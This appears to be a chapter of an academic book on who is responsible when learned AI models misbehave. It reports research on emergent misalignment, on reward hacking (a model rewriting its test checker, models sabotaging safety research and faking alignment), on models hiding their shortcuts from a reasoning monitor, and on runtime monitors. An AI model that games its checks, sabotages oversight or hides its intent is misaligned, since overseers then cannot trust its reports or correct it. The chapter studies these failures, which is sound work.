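In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026), a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that people have gone too far in treating models as actors. He examines the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe the dangers of their models and promise safeguards. These dangers include models evading control or pursuing their own goals. In his view, the frameworks and the laws based on them present the model as the sole cause of such failures.

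Singhal traces a model's conduct mainly to four human sources: the training data, people's rankings of its answers, the written principles its developer trains it on, and the thresholds that determine which safeguards apply to it. Under Anthropic's principles, for example, its model Claude should consider, when uncertain, how a thoughtful senior employee of the company would react. Singhal calls the result "a conscience on loan". On his account, a model that "goes rogue" breaks a limit that people set without anticipating the circumstances. He argues that safety work in this sense creates the agent it is meant to guard against, because developers train judgement into the model for safety and then describe that judgement as the model's own.

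This is a good criticism of accident reports that stop at what the model did. It is less convincing as a claim about responsibility, because calling something a failure of the machine does not have to excuse anyone. Engineers say that a bridge failed and then ask who designed it. Singhal says that the model absorbs the blame "in explanation if not in law", and acknowledges that the frameworks place duties on developers. He considers the objection that, under the frameworks, developers already assess risks in use and assign responsibility within the company. He replies that the developer still chooses which risks to count, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

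Singhal also does not show that safety training makes models more independent. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on insecure code, and it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. This shows that narrow training data can change a model's behaviour widely, but the experiment did not involve safety training. Singhal accepts that training sometimes produces behaviour that none of the contributors anticipated. Tracing the model's judgement back to them does not show which of them should have foreseen that behaviour, so his account has the same weakness as Hilbert's chain.

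His practical proposal is more original. A developer that keeps its methods secret would be responsible for every reported effect of its model unless it could show that the model was not the cause. A developer that registers its training practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. Singhal does not specify whether meeting the standard would protect the developer from liability. If it did, the choice would resemble one between strict liability and negligence with a well-informed court. In the earlier example, a careful company would then expect to pay 7,000 if it stayed secret and 5,000 if it registered, which would give it a reason to make its care observable. It would also be free again to deploy the model worth only 6,000. Secretive developers would have to disprove even unfounded reports.

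## How far objectives and hyperparameters fix what a model does

The instrument view and the gap view differ first on how much a designer can foresee. If people can predict a model's behaviour from its objective and hyperparameters, its designer is in much the same position as an engineer choosing a controller's gain. If they cannot, the designer may have a better excuse than the engineer.

In a strict sense, people's choices fix nearly everything about a trained model. Training is a computation, and a designer who repeats it with the same data, settings and random numbers, on hardware that does its sums in the same order, gets the same weights. But the designer may not be able to predict those weights before the first run. For the toy heating policy with one weight, the designer could calculate where training would end. Nobody has such a formula for a large network, so its designer has to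 train the model and examine the result.

The finished model may not do what the designer meant, for any of four reasons. A company that trains a controller for the lifts in an office building could run into all of them:

1. The objective can be wrong. The company asks for the shortest average wait, although its tenants also care about the longest one.
2. The data can be unrepresentative. The traffic records come from a month when one floor stood empty, so training gave the controller no practice in serving it.
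3. Chance can decide between policies. Two training runs with different random numbers reach the same average wait, but one controller parks idle lifts in the lobby and the other parks them near the top.
4. The model can generalise badly to new situations. A conference fills a single floor, which never happened in the records, and the controller sends every lift there and leaves the other floors without one.

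These causes often act together. If the data leave several policies equally good, training settles on one of them by chance, and the difference may not be visible until something new happens. Separating the causes is still useful because the designer has a different remedy for each: rewriting the objective, collecting other data, training several times, or limiting where the model runs.

### The quiet floor

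Suppose 100 people call a lift in an hour, 95 of them on busy floors and 5 on a quiet one. Under one policy, everybody waits 30 seconds. Under another, the lifts stay near the busy floors, where people wait 20 seconds, while those on the quiet floor wait 200. The average wait is then (95 × 20 + 5 × 200) / 100 = 29 seconds. Training that minimises the average wait favours the second policy, which reduces the average by one second but makes people on the quiet floor wait much longer. An objective like this may have caused what happened to the executive in Matthias's story.

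Squaring each wait before averaging reverses the ranking. The first policy now scores 900. The second scores (95 × 400 + 5 × 40,000)/100 = 2,380, because a wait ten times as long counts a hundred times as much. Squaring doesn't protect the quiet floor completely, though. If its passengers waited 100 seconds instead of 200, the second policy would score 880 and rank first again.

The designer could also keep the average and add a penalty for every second of waiting beyond the first 60, multiplied by a hyperparameter λ. Under the second policy, five people exceed the limit by 140 seconds each, an average of 7 seconds across all 100 passengers. The second policy therefore scores 29 + 7λ, against 30 for the first. With λ = 0.1 it scores 29.7 and still wins, at the expense of the quiet floor. With λ = 0.2 it scores 30.4, so the first policy wins and the quiet floor is served sooner. Anyone can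 calculate by hand, before training starts, that the two policies tie at λ = 1/7.

A designer who knows the objective and has a rough idea of the traffic can foresee the stranded floor, whether or not the controller learns, and so has no more excuse for it than for setting a gain outside the safe range. The building's manager, who operates the system, may never have seen the objective but knows which floors are quiet.

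### The same settings and a different model

The lift calculation assumes that training finds the policy that scores best, which it often doesn't. Measuring waits in minutes instead of seconds divides every average wait by 60 without changing which policy is best, but the scale of the numbers can determine whether training works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) multiplied the rewards for a simulated running robot by various constants. With one algorithm, the robot failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. Two objectives can therefore rank all policies identically and still produce different models.

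Other settings that look like technicalities also had large effects. With the PPO algorithm, a network with two layers of 64 units scored about 2,200 on the running task, while one with layers of 400 and 300 units scored about −1,200. Henderson and colleagues suspect that the bigger network needed different values for other hyperparameters. They also tested three implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, which scored about 1,940, 830 and 200 with networks of the same size.

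Designers choose the network and the program, but not what the random seed will do. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, the seed can affect both the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters. Henderson and colleagues trained the running robot ten times with identical hyperparameters and ten different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two groups differed significantly on a standard statistical test, as if they came from different methods (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The p-value is best read loosely, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look lopsided. But anyone who had trained only five robots could have been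 seriously wrong about what the settings produce.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain how this can happen even when every run looks like a success. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on the designer's test. Their simplest example needs no neural network. Early in an epidemic almost everybody is still susceptible, and the number of infected people, I, follows approximately

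dI/dt = (β − 1/D)·I

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10, and it fits β = 0.7 with D = 2 just as well. In the standard model of an epidemic, the first pair leads to a peak at which 30% of the population is infected at once, and the second to a peak below 5%. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on its starting guess for D. More early case counts would barely help, but doctors can settle the matter by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

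Neural networks have the same problem with millions of numbers instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A classifier's score on the standard test was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated pictures. A larger model trained on far more data scored 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, and its scores varied less, but their spread was still about nine times that on the standard test.

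The group found the same pattern in models meant for clinics. They fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy differed more from model to model on these photographs than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera was not enough to explain the increase.

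D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures that come from the data and that every copy of a model is likely to share. In an earlier study, a program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The ink helped to predict cancer in the training pictures, so any well-trained copy would use it, but it would be missing if the program was used before a doctor had examined the patient. A designer can notice the ink by looking through the pictures, but can't tell from the data which of 50 seeds will produce a model that works with a new camera.

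The effect also appears in more recent models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model. They did this six times with the same 460 hours of recorded speech, changing only the random seed. The six versions' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on familiar test recordings and by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection, where the version that had done best on the familiar test did worst.

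The seeds also changed whom the recogniser served badly. In nine runs combining three random seeds with three degrees of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression, which the designer sets, accounted for 8.3%. Compression accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the gaps between age groups and between men and women. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

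Even a change of objective can have less effect than a change of seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. The runs rewarded for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of how far behaviour depends on the reasoning, and the runs rewarded for faithfulness scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, while the accuracy runs alone span 0.18. With one run of each kind, a designer could have concluded that rewarding accuracy made behaviour depend more on the reasoning than rewarding faithfulness did.

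Training can, however, fix a behaviour that it targets directly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Test scores varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe, but all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained with different seeds diverge and then slowly converge again, while smaller ones never reconverge. Even the larger models converge less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

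A designer who cannot predict what a given seed will do can still measure how much seeds matter by training the model several times with different seeds and comparing the results in unfamiliar conditions. This matters when assigning blame. For a speech recogniser, the comparison takes only a few extra runs. For the initial training of a very large language model, it may cost more than any company would pay, and the designer then has to release one model without having seen what other seeds would have produced.

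### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Even a designer who has never heard of seeds would expect trouble with a pixelated picture. The insecure-code result that Singhal cites was much harder to predict. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the designers want.

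The effect depended on how the code was presented as well as on the code itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it did not arise when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. A designer who scanned the files for insecure code would therefore have found much the same code in the harmless educational data set as in the harmful one.

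Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. When a user asked the version trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Versions trained on correct answers showed no such effect. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and subtle errors are also easier for designers to miss when they check data.

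The finding has held up on other models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers asked three fine-tuned versions of a model 168 questions outside the subject of their training, eight times each. The version trained on medical data gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports version 27.3% and the finance version 34.5%. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code made answers less aligned in all four model families tested, including one model with 397 billion parameters.

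Nobody could have inferred this from the settings. The objective was to imitate the answers in a file about Python or brake pads, and neither the examples nor the hyperparameters mentioned bank robbery. Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation, but only from looking inside the finished models. They found an internal pattern of activity they associate with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. On this account, training on bad answers strengthens a pattern the model already had from earlier training, and this affects its answers on every subject.

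That pattern sometimes appeared before the group's ordinary questions revealed a problem. Further training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers more often when researchers put ordinary questions inside a code template than when they asked the same questions without it.

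Operators who fine-tune a model for their own business run a milder version of this risk. In the tests described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every case, but how much more depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after training that was identical except for the seed. An operator could have expected the model to become more harmful, but could not have predicted exactly how much.

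### Reward hacking

Designers who train models to write software usually reward them for passing tests, because a computer can run tests millions of times and a person cannot read that much code. Passing the tests is a stand-in for the designer's goal of a working program. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A simple hack is to make the program exit before any test has run, so that no test can fail. Another is to look up the test's inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

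This is the lift problem again, with a much larger set of possible policies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted flaws in the scoring of written answers, such as extra credit for self-praise. Once the model learned to exploit a flaw, the measured reward kept rising while a clean score, without the flaw, fell or levelled off. The timing varied a good deal, and in two settings this never happened, perhaps because the behaviour was too rare to turn up during training.

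The form a hack will take is also hard to predict. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two models that learned to cheat at a number puzzle. One rewrote the checking program so that it always reported success, and at its peak it cheated about 96% of the time. The other changed the target number to one it could reach, and its cheating peaked at about 60%. The models differed in size and earlier training, and *Countdown-Code* attributes the form of the cheating partly to the earlier training. Still, a designer who knows that a test file can be edited knows enough to protect it, whichever hack the model would have found.

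Telling a model not to cheat is a weaker precaution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model on coding tasks that it could hack, and its hacking rate on a separate set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. They first trained other copies extensively on written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. Those copies still learned to hack, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules during the later training.

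In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the consequences of reward hacking can spread well beyond coding. They trained models on tasks from the company's production training that they knew could be hacked, and told the models about possible hacks so that they would find them. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to hack went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims. The cheating followed from a flawed objective, but the sabotage arose through generalisation, since training had not rewarded it.

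Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems, replaced the tests with incorrect ones so that an honest solution would fail, hinted at the hacks in the instructions, and ran the training five times. In runs where the model learned to hack, it hacked almost every time by the end, and its misbehaviour elsewhere rose as the hacking began. Misbehaviour did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, and patching the flaws in the tests also kept misbehaviour down. In one of their checks for misbehaviour, the model works at a trading firm whose board will expand the AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the check records whether the model fabricates a violation.

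During training, a short statement added to the instructions, saying in effect that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", prevented misbehaviour from spreading beyond the tests. The model still cheated on the tests, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as a model that had never learned to cheat. Like the educational framing of insecure code, the statement changes only the context of the rewarded behaviour, not the behaviour itself. An engineer used to tuning controller gains would not expect one sentence to have such a large effect.

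The remedy is not dependable either. Jose and Stastny report that another group, which replicated Anthropic's work on other models, found no measurable benefit from it. They also tried introducing the same idea earlier, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. In interviews, the model approved of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment score, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Capable researchers had chosen the intervention for good reasons and checked that the model had absorbed it, but the effect was the opposite of what they intended.

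The evidence on how far the effects of reward hacking spread is also mixed. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. A designer can therefore expect that reward hacking may damage behaviour elsewhere, but cannot predict how badly or which remedy will work.

### Two errors in the reward

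In both of the following cases, a leading company changed what training rewarded and got a model it did not want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the update. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

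A made-up example shows how a small change of weight can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the frank answer totals 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.5. OpenAI did not have two answers with such clear scores to compare, but the objective was at fault, and the failure was foreseeable. Customers are known to like flattery, so the company could have asked what a reward for pleasing users would encourage. Some of its expert testers had also said before the release that the model felt slightly off.

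*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of actual shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned had risen from about 11 to 46.

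This is unsurprising given the reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average because the task is hard, and mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning subtracts 0.8. Taking the shortcut openly then earns 0.2, which is less than an honest attempt earns. Taking it silently still earns the full point, so the penalty discourages mentioning the shortcut but not taking it.

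The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning. In that second run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Researchers already knew of the danger. Khursheed and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bowen Baker and others, who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning teaches it to hide its intent. Google's engineers could have predicted the penalty's effect if they had known where it was being applied. They needed to check their own training code, which is an ordinary engineering duty.

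### What designers and operators could now foresee

What a designer should foresee depends on what is known at the time. Someone who fine-tuned a model on careless code in 2024 and found it recommending crimes would have had an excellent excuse for not foreseeing it. By December 2026, several groups have reported the effect in many models, so a competent designer who fine-tunes on narrow data has to take it into account. Designers have likewise had to consider the effects of random seeds since about 2020, and of penalties on written reasoning since 2025. Matthias wrote as if learning machines would always be unpredictable, but part of that unpredictability was due to ignorance, which research has been reducing.

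A competent designer can foresee that training will exploit a bad objective, and calculating two or three cases by hand is often enough to show it. The designer can also expect poor results in conditions missing from the training data, and knows that a single training run is one sample from a range of possible results. For narrow fine-tuning and reward hacking, the designer can foresee the kind of failure but usually not its form or frequency.

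Knowing the specific ways training can go wrong is more useful than knowing that software sometimes fails, because particular precautions follow from it. A designer can protect the test files, repeat the training a few times if the budget allows, ask a fine-tuned model about subjects outside its training, and avoid penalizing the model's reasoning. A designer who skipped these steps cannot claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

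The gap view is stronger where a careful designer has done all this and the model still fails in a new way. Jose and Stastny's documents are a good example, since their own checks suggested success. Misalignment that appears only inside a code template is another, at least for the first designer to encounter it. Such cases exist, though how often they escape good testing is a separate question. Ordinary controllers seldom fail in similar ways; a wrongly set gain in a thermostat, for example, does not lead to deception.

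Operators can foresee less than designers about what happens in training, because they seldom know the reward signals, the data or how many versions the designer discarded. A company using GPT-4o in April 2025 could not have known that OpenAI had given more weight to users' ratings. An operator who relied on reading a model's reasoning could not have known that the model had stopped mentioning a third of its shortcuts.

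Operators do know the setting in which the model will be used. A clinic can ask whether the designer's data included its type of camera, and a call centre can compare error rates between groups of its callers. An operator who fine-tunes a model on the company's own files takes over part of the designer's job, along with the duty to find out what else the training changed.

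## Whether a learned model can be tested and bounded like a controller

A designer who cannot predict what training will produce can still examine the finished model before anyone relies on it. Control engineers gain confidence in a controller by proving that it works from every starting point in some region, by running it many times and counting the failures, or by adding outside limits that hold whatever the controller does. If these methods worked as well on learned models as on ordinary controllers, it would matter much less that nobody wrote the policy by hand.

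### Proving that a controller is stable

Engineers can use a Lyapunov function to prove where a control system will end up without calculating its path. The function assigns each state of the system a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls along every path the system can take. The number acts like the height of a marble released in a bowl of thick honey, which keeps falling until the marble reaches the bottom, the only place it can stop. If engineers find such a function for a region that the system cannot leave, they have proved that the system will reach the target from anywhere in that region.

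For the toy process in the first section, x² is a Lyapunov function whenever the gain is in the safe range. A gain of 0.5 multiplies the deviation by 0.6 at each step, so it multiplies x² by 0.36, and x² falls from 100 to 36 and then to about 13. The engineer could calculate the safe gains directly for that process. Lyapunov functions are more useful for a pendulum or a drone, whose path usually has no simple formula.

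When the controller is a neural network, researchers often train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. Testing this function at sample points is not enough because it might fail between them, so a program called a verifier has to cover every point in the region. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for networks whose units either output zero or respond linearly. Such a network divides the space of states into many small regions and computes a flat, tilted surface over each one. The lowest point of a flat surface is at a corner, so the verifier can show that the function is positive throughout a region by checking the corners. It then checks that the system always moves downhill on that surface. For every region that fails, it returns an example of a bad state, which the researchers add to the training data. They repeat the cycle until no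 region fails. In one problem with two variables, an early candidate with eight neurons produced 16 regions, ten of which failed.

The work of proof grows quickly with the number of state variables, the positions, angles and speeds that describe the system at one moment. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives a proof for a small case, a learned controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried systems with two to twelve variables in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, proved a related property called contraction, which means that paths from different starting points draw closer together at a known rate.

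| System | State variables | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Proof that it settles close to the target | 21 hours |
| Two-jointed robot arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | Proof of stability for a controller with four layers of 64 neurons | 53 minutes, including training the Lyapunov function |
| Drone moving in a plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Proof only that it never leaves a certain set of states | 58 hours |
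| Drone in three dimensions (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Proof of contraction for a controller with two layers of 32 neurons | 11 minutes, including training the controller |
| Drone in three dimensions (Li and colleagues) | 12 | No proof, but a million simulated runs all reached the target | Not applicable |

The guarantee for the ten-variable drone applies only while the drone stays inside the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave it to later work to prove that it stays there and to enforce limits on the control signals. Some of their simulated runs left the region and came back. For the twelve-variable drone, Li and colleagues could often still find states that violated the Lyapunov condition, although every run they sampled ended well.

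Another kind of proof starts from a box containing every possible starting state. At each time step, a program computes a new box guaranteed to contain every state the system could have reached, and checks that it does not touch any unsafe state. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six such programs on 12 standard problems. In four of the problems, the controller did not meet its stated requirement. Their own program certified six of the other eight. None of the six programs could certify a twelve-variable drone or a spacecraft-docking problem with only four variables. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the best current programs cannot yet handle networks and dynamics like those in real autonomous machines.

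These limits are only partly due to learning. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking their kind of Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case and computer scientists do not expect to find one. But they also cite a proof that deciding stability is hard even for quite simple nonlinear systems without neural networks. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) uses polynomials instead of networks as certificates, and the usual method of computing them ran out of memory on a drone with eight variables. A newer method that works through the time steps in sequence succeeded. An engineer designing a controller by hand can choose a form that makes the proof easy, but ordinary training does not take proofs into account. Harapanahalli and colleagues partly addressed this by making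 the proof part of the training objective.

A proof also covers only the system and conditions it specifies. Akinwande and colleagues replaced continuous motion with small time steps, so their certificates apply only to the stepped version. A proof based on the simulated house in the heat-pump study would have left out the sunshine that warmed the real rooms. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes an earlier controller that had been verified in a ring around the target but not at the centre, where it did not supply the push needed to stay there. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the statement to be proved.

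### Why these proofs do not extend to language models

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest. Its benchmark for control certificates uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The contest also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the verifier only has to show that small changes to the pixels of particular pictures don't change the classifier's answer. Language models are built from transformers, a more complicated kind of network. One benchmark uses image transformers cut to two or three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify.

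Text creates a further problem because a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only observe answers may have to test every input. The drone verifiers avoid this because a box of numbers is easy to describe and nearby points behave in related ways. Agarwal and colleagues think proof is feasible for text only when a formal rule describes the allowed inputs, and their mathematical reduction covers a single-layer transformer.

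Proving that a learned model behaves correctly requires an exact definition of correct behaviour, which even unlimited computing power would not supply. An engineer can specify the height at which a controller should hold a ball, but nobody has a function that is zero when a traveller has received good advice and positive otherwise. Parts of an agent's job do have exact requirements, such as never paying twice for the same ticket, and researchers can try to prove separately that the agent meets them.

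AI may make it possible to formally verify larger systems, though people still choose what to prove. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and they suit the work because a checker rejects any wrong proof they propose. LLM2Cert applies this approach to control by having language models write certificates that other programs check.

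For a small physical system, a designer can sometimes publish the region in which the controller is stable, much as the manufacturer in Matthias's account describes normal use in a manual. If the controller fails inside that region, the designer has to explain what was wrong with the proof or its assumptions. The designer of a language model has no comparable document and must rely on tests.

### How much testing can show

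Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation holds for small failure rates and comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten thousand trials without a failure put the rate below about 0.03%. That may be good enough for a film recommender, but a booking agent that handles 100,000 bookings a day could pass this test and still get about 30 wrong every day. To show that a machine fails less than once in ten million hours, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure, which would take a single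 machine more than 3,400 years.

None of this is specific to learned models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the same point about conventional programs. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. To see one failure, testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.1 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

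Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One, which programmers often use, is to test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

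The other idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, all three fail together on one in a billion. But programmers on different teams may make the same mistakes, and then voting adds little. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not establish independence at such low failure rates. Networks trained from different random seeds pose the same problem. Several copies of the skin-lesion program could all rely on the surgeon's ink and make the same errors.

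Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically claim for software is fairly modest. People trust flight software partly because of how its engineers specified, wrote and reviewed it. Nobody can review a million weights as they would a program, so tests make up a larger share of the evidence for a learned model. The difference is one of degree, since large conventional programs are also hard to read.

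The conditions behind the 3/n rule are also easy to violate. If 10,000 homes run copies of the same heating controller, they accumulate 30 million hours in about four months. But if those months are a mild autumn, running the controller in 10,000 homes tests its response to frost no better than running it in one. The trials are not independent, and they do not represent January conditions. The rule also assumes that nobody is looking for failures. A customer who tries many wordings until the booking agent grants a refund is not producing random trials, so a low average failure rate is little guide to what that customer will find.

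A programmer who fixes a bug or a designer who retrains a model has a new system, and cannot simply add the old version's failure-free hours to the new one's. A system that learns in operation may never accumulate many hours on any one version. Frequently updated software has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Nobody can show by tests before release that complex software of any kind fails less than once in ten million hours, so it would be unfair to blame a designer for failing to show this for a learned model. A designer can fairly be blamed for claiming such a figure based on tests, or for releasing, with no other protection, a model whose rare failures could kill people.

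### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers can also leave the learned model unproved and enforce its limits with a component they understand. In this kind of design, a complex controller runs the system as long as a monitor can confirm that a simple, verified controller could still bring it back to safety. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites as earlier work the Simplex architecture of Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan, which was designed for safely upgrading a control system while it runs, and a 2015 report on "runtime assurance" for highly adaptive flight control.

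Suppose that in the toy process no controller can push harder than 1 in either direction, outside disturbances add at most 0.1 at each step, and damage begins at a deviation of 10.

1. **Define the states to avoid.** Here they are all deviations of 10 or more.
2. **Verify a backup.** The backup always pushes back at full strength. From a deviation of 9, the worst next value is 1.1 × 9 − 1 + 0.1 = 9, so the backup can keep the deviation from growing. From 9.5, the worst next value is 9.55, and the deviation may keep growing until it reaches 10. The engineers must therefore set the limit at 9, even though nothing breaks there.
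3. **Check each proposed action.** Before the learned controller's action takes effect, the monitor computes the worst deviation that could follow. From 8, an action of 0 leads to 8.9 at most, so the monitor lets it through.
4. **Take over in time.** If the deviation does reach 8.9 and the learned controller again proposes 0, the next value could be 9.89. The monitor rejects the action and the backup pushes back instead, which leads to 8.89 at most.
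5. **Hand back control.** The learned controller resumes once the deviation has fallen well below the limit, so that control does not switch back and forth at every step.

The same rule applies to negative deviations with the signs reversed. The deviation now stays within 9 whatever the learned controller outputs, and no one has to understand its weights. The engineers need to be right only about the process, the sensors, the monitor and the backup, as they would for any conventional machine. If the true growth factor is 1.2 instead of 1.1, a deviation of 9 can grow to 9.9 at the next step, and the guarantee fails.

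The monitor will sometimes reject actions that would have turned out well. Recht told Beyer that there is a tradeoff between robustness and performance, and that the most robust system is one that does nothing. If the designer sets a wide margin, the system loses some of the benefit of learning, while a narrow margin makes it rely more on the model of the process. The designer can be held responsible for this choice as for any other engineering setting.

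The method cannot protect against harms that nobody can define as states. A bank can block a payment above a set sum, but a booking agent's monitor cannot measure whether a customer has misunderstood the visa rules. The conversation as a whole may mislead the customer even if each of the agent's messages is acceptable. A safe backup is not always available either. The usual substitute is to stop the agent, but if it stops after paying for the flight and before reserving the hotel, the customer may be worse off than if it had continued.

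Researchers have made some progress with harms that they can express as rules about events, such as "never pay before the customer confirms". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that check such rules while an agent runs and add only milliseconds per rule. Other monitors estimate the probability of a violation and can warn of it tens of seconds ahead. The unsolved problems listed in the survey include translating ordinary language into exact rules, the overhead of checking, and scaling up. An operator can therefore bound an agent's payments and deletions fairly well but has much less control over the quality of its advice.

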